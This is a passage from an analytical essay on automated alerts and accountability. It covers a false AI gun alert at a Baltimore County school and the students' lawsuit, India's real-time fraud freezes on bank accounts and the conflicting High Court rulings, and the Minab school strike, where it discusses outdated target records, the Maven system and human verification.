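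Nashville explains why a principal looking at a picture of a possible gun would rather call than not, but it is a weak reason to accept incidents like the one at Kenwood. Catching more weapons does sometimes mean more false alarms. Gizmodo describes a school district in Utica, New York, that made a rival company's weapon scanners more sensitive after they missed a knife later used in a stabbing, and false alarms doubled. But if Fraser is right, no camera had a view of the Nashville gun, so a more sensitive setting would not have found it. Checking whether an alert is still live, as the precinct could have done at Kenwood, would not make the software miss anything either.

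### Who has answered for it

Allen said the school never apologised to him. "They just told me it was protocol," he said, according to Futurism's *Snack Crime*. That explanation contradicts the district's account of its protocol, under which a cancelled alert leads to no further action by the police or anyone else.

Each organisation involved can say that another was responsible. Omnilert forwarded the alert for human review, the district's reviewers cancelled it, and the police acted on a report from the school. The inspector general could question the district and its contractor, but its remit is education, and no comparable outside review of the police response appears to exist.

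On 17 November 2026, more than a year after the incident, Allen and the three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They allege unlawful stops and searches by the police, inadequate procedures at the district and negligence by Omnilert. According to the complaint, officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*). This seems overstated, because the district had a rule about who decides, and its reviewers followed it. The stronger allegation concerns gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it.

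According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything similar until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Such an order would cover the police as well as the schools, which the inspector general's recommendations could not.

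## India's real-time blocking of bank accounts linked to reported fraud

A bank can block part of an account, whereas police responding to a gun alert must either stop a teenager or leave him alone. If India's system for reporting online fraud blocks only the sum in dispute, it can act within minutes, before anyone has checked much, and still do little harm to an innocent person. Banks and police have often blocked the whole account instead. The Allahabad High Court's *Ashish Rawat Versus Union Of India And 6 Others* (2026), which decided eleven such cases together, describes an account that a bank blocked because of two credits, of ₹60 and ₹1, together worth less than a US dollar.

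A *hold*, which Indian officials and judges usually call a lien, blocks the disputed sum and leaves the rest of the account usable. A *freeze* applies to the whole account. The most common kind, a debit freeze, lets money in but not out.

### From a phone call to a blocked account

A victim of online fraud can call 1930, a national helpline, or file a complaint on the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal. A police officer passes the details of the payment to the banks through a shared platform, the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System. The victim's bank looks up which account received the money. If the money is still there, the receiving bank blocks it. If it has moved, that bank reports where it went and the next bank repeats the process, all in real time.

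Suppose a caller tricks a woman into sending ₹100,000 to a stranger, and the money then moves like this:

1. The woman's ₹100,000 arrives in account A, and the fraudster withdraws ₹40,000 of it in cash.
2. The other ₹60,000 goes from account A to account B, which was empty.
3. Someone uses account B to pay a shop ₹20,000 for a phone. The shop now has ₹300,000 in its account.

The woman calls 1930 an hour later. The banks find nothing in account A, ₹40,000 in account B and ₹20,000 of her money in the shop's account. Holding both sums saves ₹60,000 of her money. If the shop's bank freezes the whole account, she gets no more back, but the shop can't use its other ₹280,000 to pay staff or suppliers.

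The tracing in this example is correct because the shop did receive the woman's money. The shop is a false positive only if the aim is to find people who took part in the fraud. As with ICE's student records, an accurate match does not by itself show wrongdoing.

Tracing is less certain when an account also holds other money. If account B had contained ₹20,000 in wages before the fraud, its owner could have bought the phone with the wages, and the balance alone would not show which money was spent. The platform's records are also incomplete. In the Delhi High Court's *Pay 10 Services Private Limited versus Union of India* (2026), police from Tamil Nadu explained that the portal's trail omits transfers made on dates other than that of the reported payment. Officers have to trace those transfers by hand from bank statements.

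The facts in the Delhi High Court's *Tanmay Maini versus State, NCT of Delhi* (2026) resemble the example. A woman reported losing ₹128,368. Police traced ₹31,796 of it to an account at one bank, and ₹21,674 of that to an account at another bank held by Maini, a student. Maini said the money was payment for his mother's decoration work. His bank told him it had placed a hold on ₹21,674, but it had frozen the entire account, and he could not pay for daily needs.

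### Fast blocking and slow return

From April 2021 to November 2025, victims reported losses of ₹52,969 crore through the system, according to the procedure that India's Ministry of Home Affairs issued on 2 January 2026. A crore is 10 million, so this is about ₹530 billion, or nearly $6 billion. The system saved ₹7,647 crore, of which ₹167 crore had gone back to victims. For every ₹1,000 reported lost, it saved about ₹144 and returned about ₹3.

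The ₹7,647 crore saved supports acting quickly, because most of it would presumably have been lost if the police had written to each account holder first. About 86% of the reported money was lost anyway, which suggests that many victims report too late or that the banks are still too slow.

About 98% of the saved money had yet to reach a victim, and the speed of blocking does not explain why. Once a bank has blocked the money, somebody has to decide whether it belongs to the woman who lost it or the shop that took it as payment for a phone. This can be hard, since both may be innocent. The block also removes the urgency for the police, because the money can no longer be moved.

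The totals don't show how often innocent recipients were in the shop's position. They would presumably count a hold on the shop's ₹20,000 as money saved, but they would omit the other ₹280,000 if the bank froze it.

In *Problem With CFCFRMS*, a LiveLaw article, Kushwaha (2026) writes from experience as a lawyer for people in that position. One client, an architecture firm in Kochi, found more than ₹1.35 million on hold in two of its accounts. According to Kushwaha, investigating officers rarely answer the telephone, and those who do tend to summon the account holder to the police station and then refuse clearance. Victims are told that part of their money is safe but cannot access it. Kushwaha concludes that "everyone is a victim and nobody is accountable". This is one lawyer's account, but the restoration figures are consistent with it.

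### What the 2026 procedure requires

The Home Ministry's procedure separates a quick hold from a later seizure. For the hold, police rely on sections 168 (preventing crimes), 94 (demanding documents and other evidence) and 106 (seizing property) of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), India's code of criminal procedure. The request to the bank must come with an electronic notice under these sections.

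Section 106 allows police to seize property. Any police officer may use it, without a senior officer's approval, if someone alleges or the officer suspects that the property is stolen, or if the circumstances suggest a crime. These grounds concern the money, so the officer need not suspect the person holding it. The officer must immediately report the seizure to a magistrate, the judge who handles the early stages of a criminal case, and a junior officer must also report it immediately to the head of the police station.

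To order a seizure under the procedure, police also need a first information report (FIR), the document that formally opens an Indian criminal investigation, and must send the bank a copy. Before ordering the seizure, the investigating officer "may" check the transaction with the account holder and the bank and allow a reasonable opportunity to explain it. This is a sensible time for an explanation because the hold has already secured the money, although "may" leaves the choice to the officer.

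The hold should cover only the disputed amount. The legal publisher SCC Online reports that the platform's FAQ already limited banks to that. If a bank is asked to hold ₹20,000 in an account containing ₹300,000, the platform's rules give it no authority to freeze the other ₹280,000.

Account holders can challenge a block in four stages, which Upadhyay (2026), in *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*, sets out:

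1. The account holder complains to the bank, which checks the customer and the transaction. If it finds the complaint appropriate to pass on, it must submit it through the platform within seven calendar days.
2. The investigating officer considers it.
3. A district grievance officer reviews the result.
4. A state grievance officer hears any appeal.

The bank's deadline matters because the customer can visit a branch, while the police station may be in a different state. But the bank acts only as a filter before the investigating officer makes the first decision. The police do not have to identify the complainant to the account holder. It is more important that the bank gives the shop in the example the amount and date, since the shop could probably use them to work out which sale was in question.

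People whose accounts are blocked can use the grievance procedure only if they know about it. The Meghalaya High Court's *Notification 28.04.2026* (2026) published the procedure almost four months after the ministry issued it. In August the Allahabad High Court, which said it was "flooded" with petitions about blocked accounts, ordered banks in its area to display the procedure in branches and on their websites.

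### Whether the police need a magistrate first

India's High Courts disagree about whether police can block an account under section 106. Some hold that police must use section 107, which covers the proceeds of crime and gives the decision to a court. An investigating officer needs a senior officer's approval to apply to the court. The court normally gives the account holder 14 days to object before it *attaches* the money, which means no one can use it while the case continues. If the court finds that the money came from crime, it orders a district official to distribute it to the victims within 60 days.

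In 2025 the Kerala High Court distinguished seizure from attachment, and the Bombay High Court followed it that November in a case brought by Kartik Yogeshwar Chatur and others. The old criminal code let police seize property but had no general provision for attaching the proceeds of crime. Parliament kept the seizure power as section 106 and added section 107 to fill the gap. On this view, police seize property under section 106 to preserve evidence, and anyone who wants to keep money available for victims has to go to a magistrate.

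The Bombay court cancelled the police orders and allowed the account holders to seek compensation. It did not stop banks from holding disputed sums under the platform's rules. The legal basis for those holds is in question, however, because the Home Ministry's procedure itself cites section 106.

The Delhi High Court took the same view in January 2026 in a case about Malabar Gold, a jewellery business. Banks had marked about ₹13.7 million of its deposits as disputed because a customer was suspected of fraud. The court held that a customer's offences did not by themselves justify blocking the jeweller's accounts, and that the business was entitled at least to reasons. The court also said it was settled law that police can freeze accounts only through section 107.

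The Allahabad High Court disagreed in *Ashish Rawat* in April. It relied on Supreme Court decisions that a bank account is property police can seize without warning its holder. It treated section 106 as a temporary power for the start of an investigation and section 107 as a longer-lasting one. It also read the Bombay ruling as rejecting only freezes of more than the suspected money. That reading is generous, since SCC Online reports that the Bombay court found no power to freeze accounts under section 106.

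According to LiveLaw (2026), the Karnataka High Court held that a debit freeze made for an investigation needs no prior approval from a judge and does not become an attachment just because it restricts the account. The case concerned an alleged unregulated deposit scheme.

| Ruling | Can police act without a magistrate's order? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombay, November 2025 | No, for freezing an account | Freezes cancelled, but banks may hold disputed sums |
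| Delhi, January 2026, *Malabar Gold* | No | Freeze held illegal |
| Allahabad, April 2026, *Ashish Rawat* | Yes, with an immediate report to a magistrate | Hold on the suspected sum only |
| Delhi, April 2026, *Tanmay Maini* | Not decided | Hold on ₹21,674 |
| Karnataka, 2026 | Yes, for an investigation | Order to unfreeze the accounts set aside |

The Allahabad reading seems to fit section 106 better, because the section covers "any property" and closely follows the old section that the Supreme Court had already applied to bank accounts. But those decisions concerned a code without section 107, so they don't settle whether Parliament narrowed the older power by adding it. The Bombay reading also has a practical advantage for victims, because section 107 at least leads to a court decision and a deadline for payment. A fast seizure alone doesn't return their money, since the Supreme Court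 has held that police may not use their seizure power to hand property to whoever they think owns it.

### The argument that a warning would let the money escape

In *Ashish Rawat*, the government's lawyers defended blocking accounts without notice, arguing that police have to act without delay to stop further misuse and that section 106 requires only a report to a magistrate afterwards. The court agreed that requiring notice would defeat the purpose of blocking. A fraudster who receives a warning can empty the account from a phone almost immediately.

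This is a convincing argument against prior notice, but not for letting police act without a magistrate. Section 107 already allows a court to attach money immediately and hear the account holder later if notice would defeat the attachment. The better argument against requiring a magistrate first is that getting a senior officer's approval and applying to a court could take hours even without notice, and the money may pass through three more banks in that time.

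Police could block the money first and have a magistrate examine the block soon afterwards. Another Allahabad ruling, *Khalsa Medical Store* in January 2026, required something close to this. Police must tell a magistrate within 24 hours of asking for a block, or the block may be void, according to Verdictum's *Investigating Officer To Provide Seizure Order To Bank*. The notice to the bank must state the amount. The bank can refuse a request without a copy of the complaint or FIR, and is liable for the customer's losses if it blocks an account without following proper procedure.

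The main weakness of relying on a later report is that police may not file one. In *Ashish Rawat*, three of the eleven cases needed no further ruling on the freeze, mostly because banks had already unblocked the accounts. In the other eight, the court found that police had not complied with section 106. It still let the banks hold the suspected sums and told the account holders they could go to a magistrate themselves. In *Khalsa*, the same High Court had cancelled a defective notice and ordered the banks to unfreeze the accounts. The approach in *Ashish Rawat* protects victims' money better but gives police little reason to file the report next time.

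Cancelling the block can also do harm, because victims may lose their money when police are careless. A Delhi trial court released the accounts of a man accused in a $40 million international fraud because the freeze violated sections 106 and 107, according to SCC Online's *Delhi Court directs de-freezing of bank accounts* (2026).

### Making the action smaller instead of slower

Limiting a block to the disputed sum avoids much of this conflict. It does not slow the police down, because a bank can hold ₹20,000 as quickly as it can freeze an account. It also saves just as much of the reported money, provided that the amount is known. The benefit goes mainly to people wrongly caught in the trail, and for some of them it is very large:

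- The account with the credits of ₹60 and ₹1 became usable again under an interim court order, except for ₹61.
- A government teacher's salary account had been blocked since November 2024 over a ₹10,000 credit, and the teacher was missing home loan payments.
- Ritesh Yadav, who supplied building materials, had accounts blocked at several banks because of a disputed ₹36,000. The court told the bank to hold ₹36,000 and release the rest.

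In *Maini*, the police agreed to the same solution, and the Delhi court did not decide whether section 106 allowed it. The student regained the use of his account, subject to the ₹21,674 hold and any new request from police in Telangana, who were investigating another complaint. Courts that disagree about the law therefore often issue similar orders.

The Tamil Nadu police raised a serious objection in *Pay 10*, though. They argued that officers often can't isolate the exact disputed amount until they have matched transactions to victims. The account belonged to a company that processes payments for merchants, so money from many people could pass through it. The court did not rule on the argument because it was deciding only which judges should hear the case.

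The objection is much stronger for a payment company than for Maini, because police could state the exact amount of his disputed credit. Under *Khalsa*, police may never ask for a whole account to be blocked, but when the amount is unknown, an extreme case may justify a short freeze. The officer must then send the bank the seizure order, the case number and the amount within three or four days. These two rules are hard to reconcile, but a freeze that must be limited to a stated sum within days is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty.

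A hold does less to address the government's concern about further misuse. If the account belongs to a *mule*, someone who lets fraudsters use it to move money, holding ₹20,000 leaves it open for the next victim's payment. Police may then have good reason to block the whole account, but one incoming payment does not give them the evidence they need about its holder. The procedure also lets banks suspend an account's digital banking, which may stop rapid transfers while leaving the holder some access through a branch.

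Holds that are each correctly limited can still block too much in total when several police forces act on the same money. One petitioner in *Ashish Rawat* faced complaints from five states for sums that add up to ₹209,638. But the two amounts listed for Gujarat total ₹40,000, the same as one of the amounts listed for Haryana, and those entries share a complaint number. The same amount, ₹41,694, is listed for both Karnataka and Kerala. If these are duplicates, the disputed money is only about ₹128,000. Someone has to compare the complaints to prevent duplicate holds.

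Banks also have to follow the limit. The Bombay court found that some had frozen accounts when police had not asked for a freeze, and others had acted without any communication from police. They were probably being cautious. A bank that lets stolen money leave may have to answer to the victim and the police, whereas a customer whose account is wrongly frozen often has to hire a lawyer to get a response. *Khalsa* is meant to change this by making banks liable for improper blocks.

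A hold on a small sum can still last too long. Maini had lost access to ₹21,674 that he said his mother had earned, and a student or a day labourer may need that much for rent. Limiting the amount held makes it easier to justify acting before hearing the account holder, but does not justify leaving the dispute undecided for months.

### The Supreme Court's orders

The Supreme Court has not yet chosen between the High Courts' readings of sections 106 and 107. In January 2026 it agreed to examine a petition for uniform rules on freezing accounts, including a written, reasoned order and notice to the account holder within 24 hours, according to LexisNexis' *SC agrees to take up plea for SOP on freezing* (2026). Most of its relevant orders have come in another case, which it began itself in 2025 over "digital arrest" scams, where callers pose as police and frighten people into paying.

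The Pioneer's *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 the court told all states to get the platform's grievance and money-restoration parts running quickly. People with blocked accounts should ordinarily be encouraged to try the grievance process first, but they can still go to court. The court gave the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, four weeks to write a procedure for mule accounts. It also asked for figures by state and by bank on grievances registered, grievances resolved and money restored. Those figures could show which police forces and banks leave people waiting, though a count of grievances will miss anyone who does not know how to file one.

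The court's latest order, on 30 November, requires banks to release money to victims within 48 hours of receiving a refund order from a competent authority, according to *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026). A bank that takes longer must record specific reasons for the delay and send them to that authority. Victims had complained that banks took weeks or months to pay even after such an order. The court also asked the Reserve Bank to consider stronger safeguards, including checks for money moving unusually fast, in its planned rules on bank liability.

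The 48 hours begin only once an authority has decided who should get the money. In the example, the woman and the shop could still wait months for a decision on the ₹20,000.

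## Military targeting at speed and the strike on the Minab school

A mistaken missile strike cannot be reversed the way a wrongly blocked bank account can. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American target records listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years and an American analyst had recognised it as one in 2019.

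In this case, more than a decade passed between the flag, which was the entry in the target records, and the strike. The process was rushed only at the end.

### What each approval is supposed to check

American targeting doctrine separates *deliberate* targets, which planners choose in advance, from *dynamic* ones, which turn up during the fighting. A commander who spots a missile launcher on a road may have minutes to act, while a naval base can stay on a target list for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, maintains that list, and military lawyers review it.

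| Step | What it should establish | What sources report about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Target record | The site has a military use | The record dated from when the building belonged to the base |
| Vetting | The intelligence is accurate | Unclear whether anyone asked for it |
| Validation | The attack is lawful and serves the campaign | Target developers did not know of a school |
| Harm estimate | How many civilians the chosen weapon may kill | Not public |
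| Approval | The military gain justifies the expected harm | Commanders bypassed warnings that data were old |
| Final review | Nothing has changed in the last day or two | Unclear whether anyone compared new images with old ones |
| Damage assessment | What the strike actually hit | Two of three stages finished within a week |

Most of these checks take the target record as given, so they are not fully independent. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the navy of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force, has little reason to object. A planner will estimate civilian deaths from the number of civilians expected on a naval base. Several people can therefore approve the same mistaken entry in good faith.

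Vetting is the step that checks a target's record, and doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, quotes no official who could confirm that vetting took place. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Without vetting, a record can go unexamined for a long time. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites a former senior defence official who said specialists designate buildings years ahead and may not look at them again until somebody considers a strike.

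### The Maven Smart System and the first day

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. The *Maven Smart System*, which the American company Palantir supplies, brings satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data into one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. According to Albergotti, this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system can also suggest targets, rank them and help choose the weapon. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it for these purposes in Iran.

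Accounts differ on what the language model in the system did. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, says Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, and adds that military AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones already on a list. Neither account establishes that software selected the school.

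American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. This doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many people worked at once and much of the preparation came earlier. After the first day, the average fell to about 410 targets a day.

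The military reason for striking so many targets so quickly was that some of them could move. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, was among those killed on the first day, and leaders who know a war has begun do not stay where the enemy expects them. Missile crews and boats can also leave their bases. But this reason does not apply equally to all 1,000 targets, and it is weaker for a building than for the people or equipment that might be in it.

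### How a school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the neighbouring base in a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some pupils were the children of Guard officers. That does not affect whether the school was a lawful target, because officers' children are civilians.

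The change was readily visible to people outside the military. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, cites a Reuters finding that the school had been online for years, with photographs of its pupils, and appeared in a local business listing. Satellite images showed coloured walls from 2018 and playground markings in the months before the war.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to the Los Angeles Times report, that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed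 out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

A missing link between computers does not fully explain the error, because staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school and nobody corrected the entry. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that different staffs and agencies did not learn enough about the analyst's discovery, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

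A second protection, the Pentagon's *no-strike lists* of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites, had weakened. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the office stopped updating the lists after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of such cuts. The cuts may well have mattered, but Bryant also said the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. If the school was missing from the list, the omission may predate the cuts.

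In July, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the last days before the war that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. The warnings appeared in the software used to develop targets. Two sources said commanders bypassed them for "expediency", as staff rushed to supply targets for the opening of the war. The sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

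The first failure was in 2019, when the correct information existed but was not passed on. The second was in 2026, when commanders had a general warning that their information might be wrong, but apparently none that named the school. All of this comes from unnamed sources, though several news organisations with different sources agree that the data was old. The Washington Post (2026), for instance, independently confirmed that the first inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably to an error on the target list.

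### How many people died

News of the first bombs on Tehran reached the school at about 9:40 that morning. Staff began calling parents to collect their children, and many children were still waiting when the first missile struck, between about 11:15 and 11:20. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. Some reports describe a third.

Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, a figure many organisations repeated. In April the Minab prosecutor revised it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths. The lower figure includes only people Airwars could identify by name from sources other than the Iranian government. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. Airwars also records at least 95 injured.

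Other totals are less reliable. Klare gives more than 170. Cohen and The New Arab both cite Iranian media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 deaths, but 168 seems to be the total number of deaths rather than the number of children. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records an early official count, from a judiciary agency, of at least 110 schoolchildren, but the agency's breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. That sum happens to match the prosecutor's later number of pupils, though the split between boys and girls differs. The Airwars range is the best available because its researchers matched names and families and explained which deaths they left out.

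### Whether the pace was to blame

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in satellite images and failed to find or record publicly available information. By their account, AI would probably have caught the error it is being blamed for. Albergotti adds that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

Critics of the campaign put more emphasis on speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". If a system generates a thousand targets, each one has to be verified, and striking them all on the first day leaves little opportunity for someone to point out that an entry looks out of date.

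The two explanations are compatible. Old data made the mistake possible, and the rush, if Cohen's sources are right, removed the last chance to catch it. Earlier reviewers had looked at this building and left the entry alone, so another hurried look at the same file might have missed the mistake too. Checking a recent image would have been much more likely to reveal it. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally go over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can request a computer comparison of old and new images if something seems odd. But a reviewer who has only the old information will see nothing odd, and so will have no reason to request the comparison.

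At an hour per target, 125 people could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in one working day. The US has thousands of people gathering and analysing this kind of intelligence, and it chose the date of the attack with Israel. Commanders could also have held back any target whose record nobody had recently confirmed and struck it on the second or third day, at the risk that sailors and boats might have left the base by then. The US Supreme Court's reasoning about the house in Hawaii applies here in part. The buildings could not be moved, so anyone who argues that the strike was urgent has to identify something else that could have been moved.

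Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that declined while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the military bought tools that multiplied its targets when it was already short of people to check them.

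The evidence establishes only a few facts. Experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the US is known to have among the countries fighting. The school had been separate from the base for years, and the records were out of date. Nobody outside the military can yet tell whether vetting took place, which officer approved this target, or what Maven displayed to that officer, and most of the argument about speed depends on those answers.

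### Whether better software would have caught it

Some targeting experts want software to compare every entry with public sources such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. If such a check marked 5% of the first day's targets, reviewers would have 50 sites to examine instead of 1,000, and seven people could review them in about a day at an hour per site. The check would find evidence such as the school's business listing, but it would miss schools that have no listing. A person would still have to judge each mismatch, because an enemy could add a fake kindergarten to a map to protect a depot.

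The targeting software reportedly did raise a warning, and commanders went ahead. Another warning would have helped only if they could not proceed until a named person had dealt with it. Such a rule concerns authority, and the military could have adopted it with the software it had.

Software can also lead forces to attack a target they would otherwise have left alone. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept with Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.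 Two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The detection was accurate, but the commander could not learn from the software whether the people in the vehicle threatened the soldiers nearby. The commander had a real reason to hurry, unlike the planners who put Minab on a list.

Shabibi concludes more broadly that no evidence supports the claim that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the system's advocates, who make the claim. The headline goes further, but a rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted AI does not show that AI caused it, because the number of strikes, the places under attack and the rules on acceptable harm can all change in the same years. A fair comparison would measure deaths per strike for similar targets, with and without the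 software. The military is best placed to make that comparison but seems not to have published one.

### Feasible precautions and honest mistakes

The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an attack that kills civilians is not always illegal. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is military. Neither the US nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but the US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

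"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A pilot under fire can check less than a planner with several weeks to work through a list. The legal test also depends on the information reasonably available to people at the time, not on what was learned afterwards.

Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the US had violated this duty, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both reached that view in March, before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. They are probably right on the published facts, because the target was fixed, the attackers chose the date, and the information was available in American files and on the open internet. The best defence would be that rechecking targets across a whole country would have revealed the timing or delayed the attack too long, but the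 Pentagon has not made that argument publicly.

A breach of the duty makes the state responsible but does not by itself make anyone a criminal. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. An officer who honestly believed that the building was a naval facility did not mean to attack a school, even if the belief was careless. Some international judgments have treated recklessness as enough, which makes the warnings important. Someone who knows that a record is unreliable and decides not to check it is closer to recklessness than someone who was simply misinformed. However, a warning about thousands of entries is weaker evidence of recklessness than a warning about one building.

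*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If none of the subordinates committed a crime, because each relied on the same bad record, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. Commanders can still be liable for their own decisions. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which can include neglect, so a court-martial is possible in principle.

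Past cases suggest that criminal charges are unlikely. In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members administratively but charged none with a crime, reasoning that they had not known the building was a hospital.

Courts offer the families little. The International Criminal Court has no automatic jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. American law bars most damages claims arising from combat. The military can choose to pay victims' families, but it would first have to acknowledge the deaths. In Michigan, some claimants eventually received money because the courts held the state liable without asking which official had erred. The parents in Minab appear to have no comparable route.

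### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to *autonomous* weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and to *semi-autonomous* ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

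Maven is a decision-support tool. It gives its output to a person who decides and does not fire weapons itself, so the directive's requirements for weapons do not apply to it. This boundary is odd because a drone that chose its own targets would need a special review, while a program that proposes 1,000 targets for officers to approve in a day would not, even if the officers approved nearly all of them.

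The strike on Minab would probably have satisfied the directive anyway, because a Tomahawk flies to a location that people have given it, and people chose this one. The directive requires those who authorise a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but it does not specify how recent the evidence must be or define "appropriate levels".

Lawmakers have noticed the weakness. In March they asked the Pentagon about Minab, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (quoted in Military Times). That is a better question than whether a human approved it. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments on automation bias give some support to that worry. Shanahan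 also warned Albergotti of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### An investigation that the public has not seen

Within a week of the strike, two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same finding, though investigators still had to establish why the military used old information and who failed to verify it. Central Command assigned the full investigation to a general from outside the command, who submitted a report in April, but none of it has been officially published.

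The government has changed its public position but has not admitted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he allowed that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told a House committee in May that the strike "correlated" with an American one and described the school as an active Guard base. He also said that 38 other incidents the New York Times had raised did not involve American weapons. Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right".

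Investigators may have needed some of this time. One official told Cohen that the failures went back years and through several layers, and that an inquiry had to be independent of the agencies involved. The official gave this as the reason for not asking the Defense Intelligence Agency for the usual third stage of damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence. The argument has some force, because the agency had supplied the outdated data. Cohen's other sources said both inquiries could have run at once. They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the same agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president and its director later lost his job.

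The Pentagon has been quicker to accept responsibility in the past. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it did so in less than a month, though nobody was punished in that case either.

A review after a strike can protect only the people near later targets, so delaying it leaves them at risk. American forces were still bombing Iran using the same records. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes, and had allowed only a handful of officers to see them.

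Members of Congress have repeatedly asked about the strike. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that about two dozen Democratic senators did so in July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. In Bovens's terms, Congress was the forum and asked questions, but the Pentagon, as the actor, declined to explain itself. HMRC's chief executive, by contrast, gave a parliamentary committee figures and an apology within weeks.

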